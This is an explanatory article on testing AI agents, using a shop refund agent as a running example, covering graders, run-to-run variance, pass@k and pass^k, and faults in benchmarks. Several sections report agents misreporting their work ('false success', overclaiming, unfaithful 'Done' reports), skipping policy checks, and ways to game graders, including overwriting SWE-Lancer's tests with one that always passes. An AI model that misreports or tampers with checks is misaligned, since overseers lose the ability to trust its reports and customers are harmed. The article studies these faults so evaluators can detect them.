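# Combining model judges with fixed benchmarks to test AI agents before and after release

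## What is being tested when an AI agent is evaluated?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The model takes in text and produces text, and the software turns some of that output into actions, such as running a search, editing a file or changing a customer's order. The software then feeds each result back so that the model can choose the next action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines agents similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". Companies use agents to write code, research questions and serve customers, and evaluate them to find out whether their work is good enough to rely on.

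Teams mostly automate grading in two ways. A fixed benchmark is an unchanging set of test cases that a program scores, usually by comparing what the agent did with a predetermined answer. A model judge is a second language model that reads the agent's work and grades it against written criteria. Many teams use both because most jobs worth giving to an agent have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't.

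### How grading work differs from grading an answer

To test a language model on single questions, a tester supplies a prompt, takes the response and applies a grading rule to it. The response is all there is to grade. An agent leaves a good deal more behind. In *Work Agents* (2026), Xu, Du and colleagues survey agents that do office and software work, and they write the assessment of such an agent as a function of five things. In slightly simplified notation:

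S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)

T is the task, E₀ the state of the workspace at the start, τ the sequence of actions and feedback, E the state of the workspace when it is assessed, and O the agent's output. V is the verification, which a program, a person or a model may do. In plain question answering, the simplest case, the system reads its material and changes nothing, so E equals E₀ and the grade depends on the answer. Once the agent can write to a database, E can differ from E₀, and the grade no longer depends on the answer alone.

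When a task takes many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that opens the wrong order at its second step may handle every later step properly and still refund the wrong purchase. The refund moves real money, so people can't simply ignore the mistake as they could a bad answer.

An agent can also report success that it has not achieved. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has changed the reservation and refunded $686 to the card, while the database has no record of either. Advani calls this mismatch between the agent's claim and the state of the system "false success". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) instead compares the claim with the agent's own record of its actions. An agent overclaims under this definition if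 its final response reports work that the record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This applies even if the delivered work is correct.

An agent can do the work it describes and still be wrong that the task is finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes a coding agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, in someone else's copy of the repository, so the requester had received nothing. An agent can also skip a compulsory policy check and still reach the correct end state. Advani discusses this as "corrupt success", a term borrowed from other researchers. A grader therefore needs to know what the agent said, what it did and what the end state was.

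### The parts of a test

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that the kettle she bought for $48 arrived cracked 12 days ago, and she asks for her money back. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, only to the original card, and only after the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. In a good run, the agent verifies her identity first, records the right refund in the database, and explains the decision clearly and in line with policy.

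*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a refund case much like this one. The guide defines a *task* as one test case with fixed starting conditions and stated criteria for success. Here the starting conditions are the customer's request, the policy and a database that contains her order. Another language model usually plays the customer. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for customer-service agents, the simulated customer has a name, an errand and a mood. One wants to return a water bottle and is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

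A *run*, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt by the agent at one task. Testers run each task several times because an agent can behave differently each time. The *transcript*, also called a trace or trajectory, is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the kettle, the outcome is the entry in the shop's refund records, or the lack of one.

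The *scaffold* is the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that turn the model into an agent. The *test harness* is the software that runs the tests. It sets up the database, starts the agent, records what happens, applies the graders and computes the grades. Many writers use "harness" for either one. The test harness also has to give every run a clean start. If the $48 refund from the first run is still in the database when the second begins, the agent may correctly tell the customer that she already has her money, and fail the task as a result.

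### A score belongs to the model and the scaffold together

Leaderboards tend to print a score next to a model's name, as though the model alone produced it. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that the scaffold also contributes at each step. It assembles the model's input, passes on tool calls, handles errors, shortens the history when it gets too long, and decides when to stop. In the refund case, one scaffold might include the whole policy in the input at every step, while another might leave the model to look it up. The same model could pass with the first scaffold and fail with the second. Zhang and colleagues point out that people read the same score as a fact about the model, the progress of the field, or the agent, and that only the last reading is well defined without further work.

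Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, it often matters more than the choice of model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models with three production scaffolds and also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. Changing the scaffold altered about as many task results as running the same agent again. Particular pairings of model and scaffold showed larger effects, but a scaffold that helped one model hurt another's performance. These results are therefore evidence against any general ranking of scaffolds, and they don't justify crediting the score to the model alone.

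How a tester should respond to this depends on what they are deciding. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that current evaluations rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold reliably, but rank the underlying models much less reliably. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, that is noise to someone comparing models in general, but useful information to the shop, which will deploy that pair. The shop should test the agent it plans to deploy, and treat it as a new agent if either the model or the scaffold changes.

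### Programs, model judges and people as graders

A grader scores some aspect of a run, and one task can have several. Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds.

A *programmatic check* is a grader written as code that always returns the same verdict for the same evidence. It may compare the final database with the expected one, search a message for a required figure, or confirm that the agent made a certain tool call. Such checks are fast, cheap and easy to debug, but they can reject a good result in an unexpected form.

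A *model judge* grades an agent's work against a *rubric*, the written list of criteria for the task. It can grade free text, where many different wordings may be acceptable. It costs more than grading with code and may grade the same work differently each time. Anthropic advises teams to compare a model judge's grades closely with those of human experts before trusting them.

*Human graders* are the slowest and most expensive of the three. They can be subject experts, crowdworkers or colleagues who read a sample of transcripts. Teams mainly use them for grading that the other graders do poorly, and as the standard for checking a model judge, although experts also disagree with one another.

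Graders also differ in the evidence they get. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a study of customer-service agents, stresses that a database comparison checks the final state, while a typical judge reads the conversation. A judge that sees only the conversation can't determine whether the refund exists, whatever rubric it uses. Either the judge needs to see the record too, or code needs to check for the refund.

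### The sense in which a check is objective

Yao and colleagues describe their database comparison as "simple and objective", and engineers often speak of programmatic checks this way. These checks are objective in the limited sense that anyone who runs one on the same evidence gets the same verdict. The height of the Eiffel Tower, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, is objective in the same way. The figure of 324 meters relies on a standard unit and on conventions about instruments, but it does not depend on who takes the measurement.

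People still choose the rule that a fixed benchmark applies. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several of the choices behind any benchmark: which users to have in mind, how to turn a general idea into concrete tasks, and which metric to score. For *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues wrote the policies and each customer's instructions, then tested and revised the instructions until they were confident that only one final database could be correct. A run scores 1 if its database matches that one exactly and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could still score 1 after issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which their policy forbids.

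The shop has to make similar choices, such as whether a refund of $47.50 passes and whether store credit passes if the customer agreed to it. Code will apply those choices consistently, whether or not they are sensible.

### Dividing up the refund task

With the rules settled, the criteria for a good run divide roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Evidence | Suitable grader |
|---|---|---|
| The agent verified the customer's identity before issuing the refund | Order and results of the tool calls | Programmatic check |
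| The database shows one refund of $48 to the original card | Outcome | Programmatic check |
| The agent described the policy correctly | Messages and policy text | Model judge or human |
| The explanation was clear and suited to an annoyed customer | Messages | Model judge or human |

Checking whether the agent acted "in line with policy" takes both code and a reader. Code can check the amount, the card and the date, but a reader has to judge whether the agent gave the customer the true reason for its decision, because that depends on meaning. The identity check is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. A program can easily confirm that the verification call came first and succeeded, but it would probably miss an agent that hinted at the answer to the security question.

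Checking the sequence of steps is right here because the policy requires that sequence. Anthropic warns against doing this by habit, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not think of. It shouldn't matter whether the agent looks up the order or the delivery date first.

The shop also needs tasks in which the agent should refuse, such as a request to refund a kettle that arrived 45 days ago. Im classifies outcomes by whether the task required a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The four possible outcomes are a correct action, a missed action, a correct refusal, and what Im calls a premature commitment, which here would be a refund that the policy forbids. The database provides little evidence about refusals because it looks the same whether the agent politely turned the customer down for the right reason, gave her a false reason, or crashed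 at her first message. Most of the difference between a good refusal and a bad one is in the conversation, so a reader has to grade it.

### Before release and during use

Before release, the shop tests the agent on tasks it has written, with simulated customers and a database it can reset. The shop knows the right answer to every task, so it can use every grader in the table, and a mistake costs nobody any money. NIST notes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks like these cannot meet every evaluation objective. One reason is the controlled setting. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the same agency, that such settings cannot account for the dynamics of real use, so developers need to keep measuring after release.

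Once the agent is in use, the customers are real and nobody has written down the right answers to their requests in advance. Some programmatic checks still work because they need only the agent's own records, such as checks of whether verification came before the refund or whether a refund the agent announced is in the database. It is harder to check whether the customer was owed the refund, because that has to be worked out from the order and the policy in each case. A busy shop has so many cases that this job tends to go to a model judge, with people reading a sample.

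## Why is one run of an agent not enough?

If the shop runs its agent once on the kettle task and the run passes, the shop knows that the agent can handle the request, but not how often. An agent that never fails would pass, but one that fails half the time would also have a 50% chance of passing. Runs differ for several reasons, and a tester can eliminate only some of them.

### Sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around it then usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a support agent has just received a refund request and has four possible next steps. The conversion formula is

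pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of option i and T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the options.

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
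| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent immediately turns the customer down about one time in 50, even though her request is the same each time. Other differences between runs may be harmless. The agent can reach the right refund whether it first looks up the order or asks a question, and two messages can confirm the same refund in different words. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise testers to separate variation in wording from variation in what the agent does.

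### Temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. On most servers, the same input can still give different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that sending one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

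The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the fastest order of addition depends on the batch size. The server's load can therefore change the last digits of a score, which is enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

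When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower in a small test, where the improved version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26. Serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that outputs diverged even when requests went in one at a time, because servers sometimes reuse stored calculations from an earlier request and sometimes redo them.

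These differences can change the scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% at temperature zero, depending only on the number and type of processors and the batch size. Numerical noise matters most when the model is uncertain. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), it noticeably changed probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but barely changed those near 0 or 1. A team using a hosted model usually can't control the processors or the batch size.

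### Tools, websites and simulated customers

The agent's surroundings can change too. The order system may time out, or a web page may have new text on it. A kettle that arrived 12 days ago falls outside the 30-day window three weeks later, so the correct answer to a task with real dates will change unless the test harness fixes the date. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, does not prevent these changes. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using snapshots of the data and recorded tool replies. Some runs also fail because the test equipment broke, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which runs each task five times, discards those runs before measuring the agent's consistency.

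The simulated customer is harder to keep constant, because it is also a language model. In one run it gives its order number in the first message, and in the next it waits until the agent asks. A tester could script the customer's lines, but they would stop making sense as soon as the agent asked something unexpected. Some variation in customers is deliberate. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs each of 16 scenarios once with a neutral user and once with an irritable one. These are best thought of as two different tasks, and the simulated user's wording still varies between runs of each.

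### How a small difference grows

Every token an agent generates becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, and so do the results of its actions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero in which a coding agent had to add a method to Django, a software package for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

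One pair of runs can't show that the wording caused the failure, because later steps could have differed for other reasons. But in the data, pairs of runs usually split early. For DeepSWE-preview, the median pair split at the fifth token at the model's normal temperature, and lowering the temperature to zero only delayed the split to the 56th token.

A bad start can do more damage in a longer task. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *SaaS-Bench* on 106 office tasks in real business software. Most of the tasks take more than 100 steps. They describe points at which an agent commits to one path, such as retrying a failed operation or moving on. An agent that spends 50 steps struggling with an unfamiliar form may have too few left to finish. Small risks also add up over a long task. If a task has 12 parts and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others,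 it gets all 12 right only 54% of the time.

### How far scores move

To see how this affects a benchmark score, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 transcripts. They paired three models with two scaffolds and ran each pair at two temperatures, zero and the one the model's developers recommend. Each of the 12 resulting agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times. The tasks are real bug reports, and automated tests check whether the agent's code fixes the bug.

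The best and worst of each agent's ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B with a scaffold called R2E-Gym scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. A developer who got the low score before a change and the high score after it would report a gain of more than five points, even if the change had no effect.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores any steadier, and it lowered some of them. DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold averaged 31.4% at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. A team that tests at temperature zero to get steadier results may therefore be testing a worse agent than the one it plans to release.

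Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement. With typical variation between runs, you need to run the whole benchmark about nine times for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point gain takes 36 runs for each version. These figures account only for the noise from rerunning the same 500 tasks.

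Averaging over 500 tasks hides most of what happens on any one of them. Shi and colleagues score each task by the weighted share of its checkpoints that the agent passes, and they restore the software to the same starting state before every run. On a task about an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.214, 0.679 and 0.000 in three runs. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. A tester would rate Qwen far above Doubao after seeing only the first run, but equal to it after seeing only the third. Shi and colleagues chose these cases because they are striking. The typical effect is smaller but still large for a benchmark. Across four models, counting the best of three runs instead of a single run raised the average score by about eight points.

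### Two ways to count success over several runs

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent. Two measures describe what happens over k runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With one run, the two are equal. If each run independently has a 75% chance of success, three runs include at least one success about 98% of the time, but all three succeed only about 42% of the time.

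Whether pass@k or pass^k matters depends on the consequences of a failure. A programmer who can test five suggested fixes and keep the one that works cares about pass@5. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the right result every time. A correct second attempt at a refund doesn't help the shop if the first sent the money to the wrong card. For the shop, pass^3 is the probability that the agent serves three customers properly when they all make the same request.

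Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate both measures from repeated runs. If c of N runs at a task succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k is

C(c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 47%. Simply cubing the observed 80% gives 51%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this shortcut runs too high on average, because it in effect lets the same successful run count more than once. They also warn against reading too much into a clean record. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will pass ten runs out of ten about 35% of the time.

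The two measures can be far apart. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, a gap of 37 points. Their introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic measures, but their results section shows that this is the gain from pass@1 to pass@5 for another agent, Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The full gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is larger.

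The models in that study are well behind today's best, but newer ones also vary between runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, ran each task three times. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%. It never succeeded on another group of 18. On a third group, GPT-6 Astra either passed or failed each task all three times. Consistency seems to depend on the kind of task as well as on the model.

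### Why the suite average misleads

Cubing a suite's average score gives its pass^3 only if every task is equally hard for the agent. The three suites below all have an average success rate of 75%.

| Suite | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 75% of the time | 98% | 42% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed half the time | 94% | 56% |
| Three quarters of the tasks always succeed, one quarter never do | 75% | 75% |

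In the second suite, the reliable half contributes 100% and the other half contributes 0.5³, or 12.5%, for an average of about 56%. The correct method, set out by Milletarì and Kundu, is to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Cubing the overall average gives too low a result whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

Real suites can closely resemble the second row. Podivilov and colleagues ran one agent five times on each of their 32 combinations of scenario and user. It passed the programmatic checks every time on 15 of them, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its average pass rate was 72.5%. Cubing that average gives 38%, but calculating pass^3 task by task from their counts gives 53%.

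Their overall quality score, which combines these checks with a judge's grades, averaged 67.3 out of 100 over the five repeats, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. A team watching only that score would have thought the agent very steady, even though half of its tasks passed on some runs and failed on others.

A team can also use the breakdown to decide what to fix. If the shop's agent always fails on refunds for gifts, it probably lacks an instruction or a tool. If it handles cracked kettles correctly half the time, it can evidently do the job, and the engineers should compare a good transcript with a bad one to find where they differ.

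### Five runs of one task are not five tasks

Suppose the shop can do 100 runs. It could write 100 tasks and run each once, or write 20 and run each five times. Running the cracked kettle task five times shows how reliably the agent handles cracked kettles, but not how it handles parcels that never arrived.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two kinds of variation. If the shop draws M tasks at random from all the requests it might receive, and runs each N times, the variance of the average score is

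τ² / M + q / (M × N)

Here τ² measures how much the tasks' true success rates differ. The second term measures how much results vary by chance between runs of the same task, where q is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

For the second suite in the table above, τ² is 0.0625 and q is 0.125. Running 100 tasks once each gives an average with a standard error (the square root of its variance) of 4.3 percentage points. Running 20 tasks five times each gives a standard error of 6.6 points, and more runs of the same 20 tasks would never bring it below 5.6.

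Treating every run as a new task makes a result look much more certain than it is. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 2.5 points when they counted the 400 runs as separate tasks, but the correct figure was 7.3 points.

If the shop only needs the agent's average pass rate, it should write 100 tasks and run each one once. Single runs can't distinguish the three suites in the table, though, because each would produce about 75 passes and 25 failures. To learn whether the agent is consistent, the shop has to repeat at least some tasks. A reasonable plan is to cover many kinds of request and save most of the repeats for those where an occasional failure would do serious harm.

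The between-task term matters because the shop wants to know how the agent will do with future customers. It drops out if the shop only wants to know how the agent does on these 20 tasks, and much of it cancels when two versions are compared on the same tasks. The formula also requires the tasks to be a fair sample of what customers ask. If the shop wrote 15 of its 20 tasks about kitchen appliances because those came to mind first, extra runs will give a more precise estimate, but for the wrong mix of tasks.

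### When the grader varies, and when it doesn't

A model judge adds its own variation, since it may grade the same transcript differently each time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, for the same reasons it doesn't guarantee stable output from the agent. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) lists model judges and regression suites among the systems that wrongly rely on temperature zero for repeatable output.

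When the shop runs a task five times and has a judge grade each run once, the scores mix the agent's variation with the judge's. Having the judge grade one transcript five times shows how much its grading varies on its own. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the variance in their quality score to the programmatic checks, which reflect differences in what the agent achieved. Most of the rest came from two of the judge's grades, which could have varied because of the agent's work, the judge's grading, or both.

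Repeating a test averages out random grading errors, but not errors that occur the same way every time. If the shop's check expects the last four digits of the card as text but the payment system stores them as a number, every correct refund fails the check, and the measured success rate is still zero after 100 runs. Anthropic advises treating such a result as a probable fault in the task, because a strong model rarely fails every attempt at a possible task.

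Faults elsewhere in the setup can be just as persistent. Kimi K2.6 came last on the AgentLens leaderboard, and the judge's written reviews showed that most of its trouble came from one tool-call formatting error that appeared in run after run. Podivilov and colleagues traced the error to the service hosting the model. Another 100 runs on the same service would probably have produced the same low score.

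A grader that wrongly passes bad work is harder to catch, because people rarely look into a good score. If the check compares only the amount, an agent that sends every refund to store credit gets 100 out of 100. When runs agree, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, separates cases where the system was right every time from cases where it gave the same wrong answer every time. Telling these apart requires a correct answer that doesn't come from the faulty check. At the shop, someone would have to read a few passing transcripts to see where the money went.

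## What can a fixed benchmark show, and when is its score wrong?

Most fixed benchmarks score an agent with a program that runs tests on the agent's code, compares a database with the expected one, or inspects the files and applications the agent should have changed. Any of these checks can fail good work or pass bad work, and researchers have found both faults in benchmarks that leading AI companies use to compare their models.

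### How the checks work

SWE-bench Verified grades agents by running tests on their code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task comes from a problem that the developers of an open-source Python package have already fixed. The agent gets the original problem report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to fix the problem. The test harness then applies the agent's change and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent passes the task only if every test in both sets passes.

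*τ-bench* compares the final database with the expected one. This suits tasks like refunds, which change a record and usually have one correct result. Phone and web tasks can be checked the same way. In AndroidWorld, according to Xu and colleagues, a messaging task counts as complete only if the message is in the phone's SMS database.

OSWorld tests agents that operate a whole computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. There is no single database to compare, so scripts inspect whatever the agent should have changed. Anthropic's list of things to inspect includes files, application settings, database contents and the properties of items on the screen. If the shop's agent had to issue refunds by clicking through a payment website, a script of this kind would check for the refund in the payment system, not on the confirmation page, which can appear even when the payment fails.

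Once someone has written the checks, a team can cheaply rerun them on every new version of an agent and hold each version to the same standard. This lets researchers track progress. On SWE-bench Verified, the best models' scores rose from 40% to over 80% in about a year.

### What makes a score valid

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for trusting a benchmark score. *Task validity* means an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. *Outcome validity* means the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

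The Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks. It is based on its developers' own experience, published reports of faults and a review of 17 popular benchmarks. The developers applied it to ten of the 17 and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

### Good work that fails

A grader can be too strict about the form of an answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved random processes that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less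 restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because the scaffold changed too, the two scores don't show how much of the 53-point rise came from the grading.

Other faults change the ranking of models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found several tasks in one of its own benchmarks where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it. Claude models lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

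It isn't always clear whether a failing grade is wrong. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the one the task required, but an airline might disagree. Suppose the shop's agent refunded a kettle delivered 45 days ago by recording it as an exchange first. The customer would be pleased, but the shop would probably want to rewrite its policy. The failing grade shows only that the final database differed from the expected one, so someone has to read the transcript to decide what went wrong.

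Coding benchmarks often reject good work because developers write the tests for their own particular fix, and those tests can depend on details that nobody else would know. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of another name will fail. Another task comes from a change that fixed three bugs at once, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

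To see how common such faults are, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required unstated details of the solution, and in 18.8% they tested features that the description left out. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the figure at 5% to 10%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

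METR (2026) found far fewer wrong failures than OpenAI did. It asked maintainers of some of these software projects to review 31 patches (proposed code changes) that had failed the tests, spread over 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. The sample is small, but the result is compatible with OpenAI's. Most of a weaker agent's failures are real, but a stronger agent solves most of the fair tasks, so faulty tasks make up a larger share of its remaining failures.

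### Bad work that passes

In 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, the user asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the one the agent started with. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks and scores 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35%. On the retail tasks, where fewer requests are impossible, the agent that does nothing scores only 6%.

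An agent could pass a few other *τ-bench* tasks by reciting the entire database, because the grader only checks whether the agent's messages contain a particular piece of text.

Some checks look for a sign of success that an agent can produce without succeeding. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. One attack makes the site's database pause, and the grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the command where it would never run, and Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. The shop would make the same mistake if it checked that the agent had called the refund tool but not that the payment had gone through.

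Other checks test too few cases. KernelBench grades code for graphics processors by running it on random numbers, but it never varied the shape of the data or its arrangement in memory. It therefore passed code that would have failed on other shapes, which raised the measured rate of correct code by about 31 percentage points.

An agent may also be able to tamper with the grader. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. The agent couldn't read the tests without the password, but it could overwrite them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

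Even small scoring errors can change the rankings on a crowded leaderboard. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect patches, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

### Correct results reached improperly

A database comparison catches the false success that Advani studied, because the refund the agent announced isn't in the records. It doesn't catch an agent that issues the right refund after skipping the identity check or misinforming the customer.

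Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of *τ-bench*'s retail and airline tasks. A model judge, also GPT-5, then read each transcript along with the policy and the expected result. It checked whether the agent had

- followed the policy
- described the policy accurately
- done what it said it had done
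- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered the customer's direct questions.

Each of these was a *gate*, a criterion whose failure fails the whole run, whatever the other scores.

| Agent's model | Retail, benchmark score | Retail, with gates | Airline, benchmark score | Airline, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
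| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of successful runs broke at least one of the six rules. Mistral's model beat Kimi on the retail tasks by the benchmark's own score but did worse once the gates applied. Consistency fell even more. GPT-5's chance of succeeding in all four runs of a retail task (pass^4) dropped from 58% to 24%.

These figures depend on the judge. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 improper successes in the airline tasks by hand and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the result. The check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, which would make the true rates higher.

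The rates are harder to interpret because the six rules differ in importance. Leaving one question unanswered counts as a failure just as inventing a price does, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future work. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate from a stricter set of rules. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect *τ²-bench* scores, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. But one rule, which the model broke in 128 of 140 runs, forbade it to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and few customers would notice or care if it did. A shop that wants to know how often its agent does harm has to decide which rules matter before it counts violations.

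### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Tests can miss much of what developers want from code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge into the project's code.

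Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission usable. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent's work still had some value. This was a small study of one agent, and METR's own staff reviewed the submissions.

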